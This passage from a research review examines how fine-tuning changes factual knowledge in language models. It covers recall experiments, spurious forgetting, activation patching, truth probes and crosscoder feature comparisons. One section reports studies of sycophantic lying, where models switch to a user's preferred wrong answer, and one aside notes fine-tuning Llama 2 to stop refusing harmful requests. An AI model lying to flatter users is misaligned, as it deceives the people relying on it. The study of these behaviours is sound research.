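Becker and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the base model on the original responses and on several altered versions. They then asked each copy about 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu benchmark and had it write short biographies of 500 people. An automatic fact-checker compared every claim with web pages or Wikipedia.

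| Responses used for training | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: number supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard SFT) | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the base model | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Written by the base model, then fact-checked | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
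| Original, without low-confidence claims | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of supported claims, but the model made far fewer claims. Compared with standard SFT, the number of supported claims fell by 24% on WildHalu and by 49% in the biographies. Unsupported claims, calculated from the same figures, fell by about 53% and 78%. Becker and colleagues describe the result as a more conservative response policy, and nothing here suggests that the model knew more. They found that the extra refusals mostly concerned subjects on which the standard model made things up, although the Recall Rewrite model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

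Training on the base model's own responses didn't help. Those responses contained false claims, and the training reinforced them.

The methods in the table changed several properties of the data at once. In a narrower test, Becker and colleagues kept the numbers of answers and refusals the same but varied what share of the factual claims in the answers were known.

| Known claims in training | Claims per training response | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
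|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The copy trained only on known claims was clearly the most accurate, while the copies trained on half known claims and on none were almost equally accurate. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady relationship. Refusals may explain the pattern. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the first trained the model to state only claims it could recall and to refuse when it had too few. The other two also trained it to state claims it couldn't recall, which would weaken the link between refusing and not knowing. The number of claims per response also differed between the sets, and the test covered only one base model.

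The results are consistent with the earlier finding that training on unfamiliar facts leads to more false statements, and they extend it to ordinary instruction data. They don't show whether the model lost facts it knew before fine-tuning.

Becker and colleagues also tested the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and two models that they trained from its base version.

| Model | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: number supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number supported | Biographies: refusals |
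|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, after SFT | 77.9% | 6,939 | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 |
| Released, after DPO | 76.6% | 7,566 | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 |
| Released, after RLVR | 78.5% | 7,235 | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 |
| Standard SFT on OASST1 | 77.9% | 7,830 | 37.3% | 5,347 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite on OASST1 | 82.7% | 6,730 | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

The later stages changed the biographies much more than the WildHalu answers. After DPO, the model declined to write 200 of the 500 biographies, yet its total number of supported claims rose by 13%. The biographies it did write must therefore have contained more true information. DPO may have taught the model some of those facts, but it may equally have led the model to write more about people it already knew. The comparison has no scores for the base model, so it can't show what SFT had already changed.

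### Testing whether lost answers come back

A fall from 95.6% to 55.8% on highly known questions could mean that training erased the facts or only made them harder to reach. Changing the prompt is one way to find out. Kotha and colleagues (2024), cited in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), found that a different prompt restored abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Their explanation was that a model implicitly infers its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning can skew that inference towards the tasks it was just trained on.

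Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested retraining, a stronger kind of help, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They used invented people so that they could control exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays, universities and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

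They then retrained the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% if they did this during the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% if they did it at the end. Zheng and colleagues call the temporary loss "spurious forgetting".

This argument depends on the split between the halves. The invented details are arbitrary, so learning one person's birthday doesn't help the model predict another's, and the held-out answers must have survived in the parameters. The loss also took only 150 steps, which seem far too few to erase the details of 100,000 people.

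Without the split, the result could be badly misleading. Suppose a model has kept only 20 of 100 bridge dates, and researchers retrain it on a random 50 until it memorises them. If they test it on the other 50, it gets about 10 right, matching the 20% it kept. If they test it on all 100, it gets about 60 right, but it learned about 40 of those from the retraining. Testing only on the retraining questions would give 100%, even for a model that had kept nothing.

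In one preliminary experiment, Zheng and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that made it stop refusing harmful requests. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised its safety score from 0% to about 99%. Those refusals taught the same behaviour that the test measured, so the recovery is weaker evidence that the original training had survived.

Real facts create a subtler problem because many are partly predictable. A person's name gives clues to their nationality, and a company's name may suggest its country. Retraining on some of these facts can therefore teach a model to guess others. Researchers can check for this by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned any of the facts and seeing how many of the other facts it gets right.

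Zheng and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss. Keeping the network's lowest layers fixed raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that used no old data reached at most 22%. A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), proposes that the disruption mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, retraining only the output layers should be enough to reverse it.

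### Recovery while training continues on new facts

Palit and colleagues found a case in which old answers came back without any retraining on old facts. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, with different sets of possible answers for each group. For example, people in group A might come from cities on one list, and people in group B from cities on another. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's lists.

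Recall of group B barely changed, but recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As the model learned them, recall of group A partly returned, then slowly declined again. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly, without a collapse.

An invented example shows how the collapse can happen without erasing anything. Suppose the model gives the right city for a person in group A a score of 5, the other cities on A's list 3 or less, and the cities on B's list 1. Training on the new people raises the score of every city on B's list by 6, whatever the question. The model now answers with a city from B's list, which scores 7. But the right city still has the highest score on A's list, and removing the extra 6 points would restore the old answer.

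Palit and colleagues derived this effect in a simplified model. Let h be the model's internal state for an old question, α the degree to which all questions resemble one another, and δ̄ the average error signal from the new facts. Early in training,

rate of change of h ≈ −α δ̄.

The right-hand side is the same for every old question, so the states for all the old questions move together and keep their relative positions. The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less for the details of individual facts. Once the model has learned the details of the new facts, the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it and the model gives the old answers again.

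To test this in the trained model, they calculated the average change in scores on old questions of the same type and subtracted it from the scores on every question. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The correction was the same for every person in group A, so it couldn't have added information about who came from which city.

They then ran a similar test on OLMo 2 1B, a real base model, using facts it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. In one run, they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned details. Recall of the old facts fell, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. In another, they trained it on real products whose manufacturers it didn't know, and recall of the old facts never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that because the kind of product hints at its manufacturer, the common shift kept helping the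 model, so training didn't reverse it.

Questions about old facts vary too much in wording to average their scores in a real model, so the researchers edited the parameters instead. They calculated how fine-tuning had changed each parameter matrix and removed the strongest single direction of that change. This brought back most of the lost facts, even in the run with real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also weakened recall of the new facts, but the edited model still recalled more old facts than an unedited model with equal recall of the new facts.

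This is better evidence that the facts survived fine-tuning than restoring a fifth of the parameters to their old values. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, describing a single direction takes about 2,000 numbers, compared with a million for the whole matrix. Removing such a simple pattern is unlikely to put back many separate facts, so they were probably still in the model.

The real products came from EntityQuestions, which Gekhman and colleagues and Ye and colleagues also used, so a common shift may explain part of the losses those two studies measured. But Palit and colleagues chose new facts whose answers never shared a first token with the answers to the old ones. In the other two studies, new and old questions of the same type probably shared many answers, such as the names of countries. According to the theory, such overlap should cause a slow and lasting loss of individual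 facts, with little or no common shift to undo.

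## Reading facts and truth from internal activations

Palit and colleagues recovered lost answers by editing a model's parameters. Researchers can also check whether tuning changed a model's facts by comparing the hidden states of the base and tuned models as they process the same text. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model has for a token after each of its layers. In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run into another and see whether the output changes. They can also train a probe on the hidden states, for example to tell true statements from false ones.

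In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each, they compared the base model with the developer's Instruct version and with a version post-trained with SFT only, on Tülu data. They tested the models on simple statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means, along with some negated versions.

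### Three runs on a pair of statements

Each pair consists of a true statement and a false one that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt contains four labeled examples, two true and two false, followed by the statement to judge and the words "This statement is:". The model should continue with TRUE or FALSE.

Du and colleagues first run the model on the true statement and save the hidden state at every layer and token. They do the same with the false statement. In the third run they use the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the state from the same layer and token in the true run. They then measure

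M = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)].

Suppose a model gives TRUE a probability of 5% and FALSE 95% for the Seattle statement, so M is −2.9. If copying one state from the Paris run raises TRUE to 80% and lowers FALSE to 20%, M becomes 1.4. That state must have carried information that helped the model judge the statement.

Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of where copying matters. Du and colleagues averaged the maps for each kind of pair. For Llama, they had 238 pairs about cities but only 25 about Spanish words. The strong effects were at the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token of the prompt.

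Using an actual false statement for the second run was sensible. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that results can depend on how researchers corrupt the input, and suggests that the common method of adding random noise puts a model into unnatural states that disrupt its normal workings.

Du and colleagues call the places where patching has strong effects "knowledge-storage locations", but their method can't establish where knowledge is stored. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching identifies where information takes effect while the model is running. The parameters that supplied the information may be in an earlier layer.

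### How similar the maps are

For the Llama family, the correlation between the base model's map and a tuned model's map was between 0.979 and 0.998 on every kind of statement. The Mistral correlations were also high, at 0.968 or above, except on negated statements about Spanish words, where the SFT version's was −0.08. The method works only if a model can do the task, and that version gave TRUE an average probability of 78% even when the statement was false, so copying in a state from a true statement could change little.

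These correlations are less impressive than they look because Du and colleagues simplified the maps before comparing them. They divided each map's range, from lowest to highest value, into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten bins to zero and gave the upper ten the values 0.1 to 1. If M ranges from −4 to 6, every value below 1 becomes zero, and differences among those weaker effects disappear. The binning also removes scale, so a tuned model whose effects were all a tenth as large as the base model's would have the same map.

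The zeros also push up the correlation. If the same tenth of the cells were active in both maps, but the values in those cells were unrelated and spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, the correlation would still be about 0.77. The reported figures are well above this, so the effects must also have been roughly similar in strength in the base and tuned models. However, on statements that one number is smaller than another, the Llama base and Instruct maps differed by 0.5 in at least one of the cells for the numbers themselves.

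Some of the agreement follows from how the models work. They process text from left to right, so the states for "The city of" are identical in the true and false runs, and copying them has no effect. Copying the last token's state at the final layer always reproduces the answer from the true run. Any two models of this type that could do the task would share these parts of the map.

Du and colleagues also tested facts from the tuning data, since their other statements might have had little to do with it. They used GPT-4o to extract 100 facts from the Tülu data and write a false version of each. On the usable pairs, the Llama base model's map had a correlation of 0.997 with that of the SFT version, which had trained on this data. But their published examples include the location of the Eiffel Tower and the author of *The Great Gatsby*, which the base model almost certainly knew already. The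 test therefore doesn't show where tuning stores a fact that the base model lacked.

The maps are reasonable evidence that these models process simple facts in much the same places after tuning, but weak evidence about whether tuning changed the facts themselves. If tuning had changed the Veldmark date from 1931 to 1958, the tuned model might still retrieve the date at the same token and in the same layers, so its map could look just like the base model's.

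### Copying states between the two models

Du and colleagues compared the content of the states by copying them from one model into the other. Copying a base model's state for a true statement into the tuned model almost always shifted the tuned model's answer towards TRUE, but copying in the other direction often failed to have this effect. They conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after tuning, and that tuning also develops new ones. They present these results only as heat maps, so it is hard to tell how often the copying failed or how large the failures were.

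The first half of the conclusion is well supported. If tuning had thoroughly reorganised how the model represents these statements, the tuned model's later layers shouldn't be able to use the base model's states. The second half depends on what "new" means. A tuned model might represent the same fact in a slightly different form, which its later layers learned to use during tuning. The base model's later layers were never trained on that form, but the tuned model could still use the old one because it began as a copy of the base model. This would produce the asymmetry without tuning having added any facts.

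Internal states copied from a tuned model sometimes work in a base model. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a model reads which object is in which box, then names the contents of one box. The base model, LLaMA 7B, got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. The base model did the task mainly with 72 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The same heads alone accounted for at least 88% of each tuned model's accuracy. When the researchers copied the outputs of one group of heads from a tuned model into the base model, the base model's performance rose to the tuned model's level.

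Several differences could explain why this worked when Du and colleagues' copying often failed. Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of selected heads rather than a whole hidden state, and the answer was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall a fact. Their models had also been fine-tuned mostly on arithmetic or conversations rather than with a full modern training recipe.

How much a base model gains from copying a fine-tuned model's activations can depend heavily on which directions are copied. In one experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the activations along one set of coordinates barely changed the base model's accuracy, which went from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along the directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. Testing only the first set might have suggested that the tuned activations were of no use to the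 base model.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, suggest another reason for failure. A model stores keys and values for earlier tokens and looks them up as it writes each new one. They copied these between fine-tuned and unmodified versions of three models. Copying from the fine-tuned version was usually enough to make the unmodified model answer in German or refuse harmless requests, but it mostly failed to transfer skills such as extracting records into a fixed data format. They propose that fine-tuning can write an instruction into the states for the prompt, and that copying this instruction works if the other model already has the behaviour. Skills seem to require the fine-tuned weights while the model writes the answer.

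For the TRUE/FALSE task, this would mean that the tuned model's later layers help turn a state into an answer, while the base model's layers don't. But the comparison is loose, because the "unmodified" models had already been through instruction tuning and most of the fine-tuning used LoRA. Loos and Eberle also found that copying more of the prompt usually had a larger effect, whereas Du and colleagues copied one state at a time. That difference can't fully explain the failures, though, because a single state was enough when Du and colleagues copied it within the tuned model.

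A further experiment could test whether tuning changed only the form of the states. Researchers could fit a linear conversion from tuned states to base states on one set of statements, then use it to convert the tuned states for statements about other facts and copy the results into the base model. If the converted states worked there, the tuned model probably represents the same information in a different form. Researchers could also copy in the tuned model's state for the same false statement. If that disrupted the base model's answer as well, the base model might be unable to use states from another model.

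### A direction for truth

Du and colleagues next looked for a property that many true statements share. They took the hidden state h at the last token of each statement, from layer 12 in the Llama models, and calculated

t = (average h for true statements) − (average h for false statements).

This difference is the truth direction. A probe can then classify a new statement by how far its state lies along t, using

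p = σ(h · t),

where σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and a p above 0.5 counts as true. Du and colleagues calculated t from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, so the probe couldn't succeed merely by learning about one topic. To find out whether tuning had moved the direction, they applied the base model's probe to the tuned models' states.

| Accuracy of the probe (%), Llama 3.1 8B | Base, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base's probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base's probe |
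|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 84.50 | 85.32 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish words | 97.16 | 98.45 | 98.88 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.72 | 91.96 | 93.12 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 96.01 | 95.64 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 94.87 | 97.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 77.72 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

The probe fitted only to the base model's states worked about as well on the tuned models as their own probes did, so tuning must have left the direction the probe uses largely intact. The results for Mistral's base and Instruct versions were similar. Tuning did change the direction associated with refusal.

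On the city statements, the base model's probe did much better on the Instruct model's states (95.91%) than on the base model's own (81.06%). Tuning may have made the truth of these statements easier to read. But the formula has no adjustable threshold, so the probe may have done better just because the Instruct model's states happen to fall more evenly on either side of zero. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would help separate these explanations.

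Du and colleagues also added t to the hidden states, or subtracted it, to change the models' answers. If D is P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

(D after − D before) / (1 − D before).

For instance, a rise in D from −0.9 to 0.8 is 89% of the largest possible change. Depending on the statements, the base model's direction moved the Llama Instruct model's answers by 66% to 90% of the maximum, and the Instruct model's own direction moved them by 62% to 88%.

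This shows that the direction can control the answer, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents truth. The prompt ends with "This statement is:", so a direction that only meant "the next word is TRUE" would have the same effect. The interpretation therefore depends on which prompt Du and colleagues used to calculate t, and the paper gives two accounts. The main text describes the prompt with four solved examples, which would leave this possibility open. An appendix says that they gave the models the statements alone, in which case nothing in the input would have led the models to predict TRUE or FALSE next.

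A direction shared by the base and tuned models cannot show that the tuned model still has every fact, because average probe accuracy, like an average test score, can stay the same when losses on some facts are offset by gains on others.

### Truth in larger models and harder cases

Tests on simple statements may also overstate what tuning preserves. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on models of up to 70 billion parameters, including on cases where a model gives up an answer to please the user. They asked a science question from MMLU, then asked it again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie.

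Ying and colleagues trained probes on plain statements that were true by definition, by logic, in the real world or in a work of fiction, then tested whether the probes could detect sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen models and conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood in the models' internal representations.

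This qualifies the claim that tuning preserves the truth direction, because the direction for plain statements becomes less useful for recognising another kind of falsehood. It doesn't show that the information disappeared, since a single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every kind of example together performed well on all of them, including sycophantic lies in the 70B chat model. However, shifting the model's activations along a direction common to all kinds of truth made its answers slightly worse. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use in that form to produce its answers.

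*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that Meta's further post-training between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B cut sycophantic behaviour roughly tenfold, but the attention heads that had responded to false statements still did. The paper also reports that sycophancy and lying use the same small set of heads in twelve models, which is hard to reconcile with the separation that Ying and colleagues found. The difference may come from the kinds of lies tested, or from studying attention heads instead of whole hidden states. Both Llama versions are tuned models, so comparing them doesn't show what happened to the heads' response to false statements when Meta first turned the base model into an assistant.

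### Neurons that adjust confidence

Du and colleagues also looked for an internal cause of the overconfidence that often follows tuning. They examined entropy neurons, last-layer units with large weights but little effect on which token ranks first. These neurons can flatten or sharpen the token probability distribution, much as changing the temperature does, so tuning might have caused the overconfidence by altering them.

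For each model, Du and colleagues picked the ten neurons that best fitted the description of an entropy neuron. In five comparisons of a base model with a tuned version, eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both models, and their weights had barely changed. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because it is based on comparing the neurons' weights, not their activity. After tuning, earlier layers could activate the same neurons more or less strongly, which would change the model's confidence even if the neurons' weights stayed the same. Recording the neurons' activity on the same questions in both models would test this.

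### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't state

A probe can also be used to look for individual facts that a model fails to give when asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of an answer by whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

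The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it writes an answer or calls the answer true, or from a probe on its hidden states. If the probe gives a higher K than every output-based score, the model has what is called hidden knowledge.

Researchers tested three tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. They trained a probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

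One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. The candidates shown were two right answers and four wrong ones, and pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of these pairs. The probe did so in all eight and ranked "Volvo Buses" first, an answer the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts.

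On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50) with the probe than with the best score from the output. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it, so repeated sampling would have missed these facts.

The probe could have learned a shortcut, but simply favouring likely answers would not explain this result. Its training examples could have taught it to do that, because they paired a correct answer that the model considered most likely with a wrong answer drawn from more random samples. But a probe that had learned only this shortcut would have ranked the added answers near the bottom.

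A more serious problem for the question of tuning is that Gekhman and colleagues tested only tuned models, and the base models might have had the same gap between recognising and producing an answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the two abilities emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes, so some gap may be normal. To show that tuning hid the facts, researchers would need to measure K from both the probe and the output, before and after tuning. If the probe's K stayed level while the output's K fell, the facts would have become harder to express.

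Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer a different explanation for hidden knowledge. They suspect that a model can output many of these facts if the prompt resembles the text in which it first encountered them. They tested 13 models, including proprietary ones whose hidden states are not public, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By their definition, a model "encodes" a fact if it can usually supply the missing name or date when given the preceding passage of the article. It "knows" the fact if it can usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object.

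GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them unless they could reason first. With reasoning, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The facts are harder than which country a city is in, and the models are much larger than those in the probe studies, so failures of recall also occur in large models.

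The size of the gap between facts encoded and facts known depends partly on how the two terms are defined. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it must pass all four to count as knowing it. If it had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though every test was equally hard. Results on questions about the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller. A long passage can also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Neither their study nor the hidden-knowledge study compares base models with tuned ones.

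*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines questions that a base model answered correctly and its SFT version got wrong. Most of the failures were answers in an unexpected format or of the wrong length, and relatively few named the wrong thing. The format and length failures were probably due more to the scoring or the style of the answer than to a loss of the fact.

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found a difference that may be harder to explain away. In a competition that required models of up to 32 billion parameters to list every correct answer to a factual query, their base model scored 0.6836 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.5681. They attribute the loss to the tuned weights, not the prompt. The two scores alone can't establish this, because the base model continued plain text while the tuned model used its chat interface, and the winning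 system also sampled up to 256 outputs and kept only answers that recurred. But a real loss would be compatible with Du and colleagues' results. Their models only had to judge a statement that already contained the answer, and a tuned model could still do that well while becoming worse at producing the answer itself.

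## Finding features that tuning adds or alters

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. Du and colleagues chose to check whether tuning had moved the directions for truth and refusal, so their probes would not have detected a change in how the model represents bridges, for example. Researchers can avoid this limit by breaking activations down into thousands of features, without deciding in advance what any of them should mean, and then checking which features differ between the base and tuned models.

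### Dictionaries of features

The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It approximates each hidden state h as a sum

h ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,

where dⱼ is a fixed direction (the decoder vector of feature j), fⱼ is how strongly that feature is active on the current token, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping nearly all the fⱼ at zero, so that perhaps a hundred features out of many thousands describe any one token. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. They can also steer the model, which means adding the feature's vector to the hidden states and seeing how the output changes.

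If tuning reorganised a model's concepts, a dictionary trained on the base model should describe the tuned model poorly. Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested this and found that such dictionaries largely transfer, as Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) report in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, the next-token loss was 1.70 with the original activations. It rose to 1.78 with activations rebuilt from a dictionary trained on the chat model, and to 1.80 with activations rebuilt from one trained on the base model. But the base dictionary explained only 61% of the variation in the activations, while the chat dictionary explained 69%, excluding a small number of unusually large activations in both cases. Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during tuning.

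### One dictionary for two models

Transfer shows that two models are similar overall, but not which features differ. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, therefore introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single activation fⱼ, calculated from both models' hidden states on the same token, but a separate decoder vector for each model:

h_base ≈ b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base

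h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat.

If a feature helps to describe only the chat model, its base vector should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of the two vectors:

Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)].

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a feature as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. The table applies these limits to four invented features.

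| Length of base vector | Length of chat vector | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Base-only |
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | Chat-only |

A "chat-only" feature can still have a nonzero base vector, because Δ reaches 0.9 when the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector. Δ also ignores direction, so a feature counts as shared if its two vectors are equally long, even if they point in different directions.

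Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each model, together about 1% of the dictionary. For almost all the shared features, the two models' vectors were closely aligned, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way there. Some of the base-only features represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Anthropic trains Claude to avoid. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features and described the work as preliminary.

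### Features wrongly labelled as new

Minder and colleagues found that many apparently new features were artefacts of the training loss. Lindsey and colleagues had kept the activations sparse with a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, of

Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖).

This penalty can produce false chat-only features. One way this happens is what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base, shortening its base vector to zero may reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error.

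The other fault, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features. Suppose both models represent bridges identically. A shared feature with an activation of 5 and a vector of length 1 for each model has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with an activation of 5 and one vector of length 1, rebuild the same hidden states and have a combined penalty of 5 + 5 = 10. The training loss is therefore the same in both cases, although only the shared feature describes the models correctly.

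To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues took the chat vector of each supposedly chat-only feature and calculated how well it could describe the base model. They looked for the multiple β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ,chat − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

over many tokens xᵢ, then did the same for the chat model. The ratio of the base value to the chat value is near 0 if the feature belongs only to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. With values of 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, the ratio is 0.75, so most of the "new" feature was already in the base model.

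They also calculated this ratio separately for the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder rebuilds and for the part it misses, called the reconstruction error. Decoupling shows up in the rebuilt part, because other base features represent the concept instead. Shrinkage shows up in the error. A feature passed if its ratio was below 0.5 in the rebuilt part and below 0.2 in the error. The first limit is fairly lenient, but we should expect some overlap even for a feature that really is new, since different features often occur together.

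In Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed the test. Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, so part of the 1% difference in Claude 3 Sonnet could also be an artefact.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of tokens, here an average of 100 per token. This discourages splitting the bridge concept, because the pair takes up two of those places and the shared feature only one. The new crosscoder labelled fewer features chat-only, but most of them passed. For a fair comparison, they also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, and more of these than of the L1 features passed at every threshold they tried. They report similar effects in two Llama 3 chat models and in models tuned with reinforcement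 learning for reasoning and medicine.

### What the chat-only features represent

The features that passed mostly concern how to handle a conversation. Some are active when the user asks for a summary or a rewrite, tells a joke, specifies a length or leaves out necessary information. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

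A few of the new features are closer to factual knowledge. One is active when the user states something false, and another concerns the limits of what the model knows. A model needs some knowledge of the truth to recognise a false statement about the world, but the base model may already have had that knowledge. The new feature could let the tuned model use it in conversation, perhaps by drawing on the truth direction that base and tuned models share. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in different situations.

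About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers of the chat template. To measure how much these markers matter, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's hidden states with the base model's, except at the markers. This brought the output about as close to the real chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of their selected features did. Much of the difference between the models therefore appears at the markers. Some of it may have little to do with knowledge, because the base model may never have learned what the markers mean.

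They used a similar method to measure how much of chat behaviour the features explain. They took the base model's hidden states, added the chat vectors of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The KL divergence from the real chat model's output measures how much of the difference remains. For tokens 2 to 10 of the response, adding the higher-Δ half of the selected BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a high Δ did not identify the more important features.

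Using every feature in the dictionary reduced the divergence by 78% on those early tokens but by only 59% over full responses. Minder and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the base model's rebuilt state and adding the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than using all the features did, so the dictionary missed at least as much of the behavioural difference as it captured.

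Minder and colleagues looked mainly at chat-only features, so their study provides little evidence about what tuning removes. A concept lost in tuning would be more likely to appear among the base-only features, which they left largely unexplored. They also studied only the middle layers of small models.

### Separating new data from a changed model

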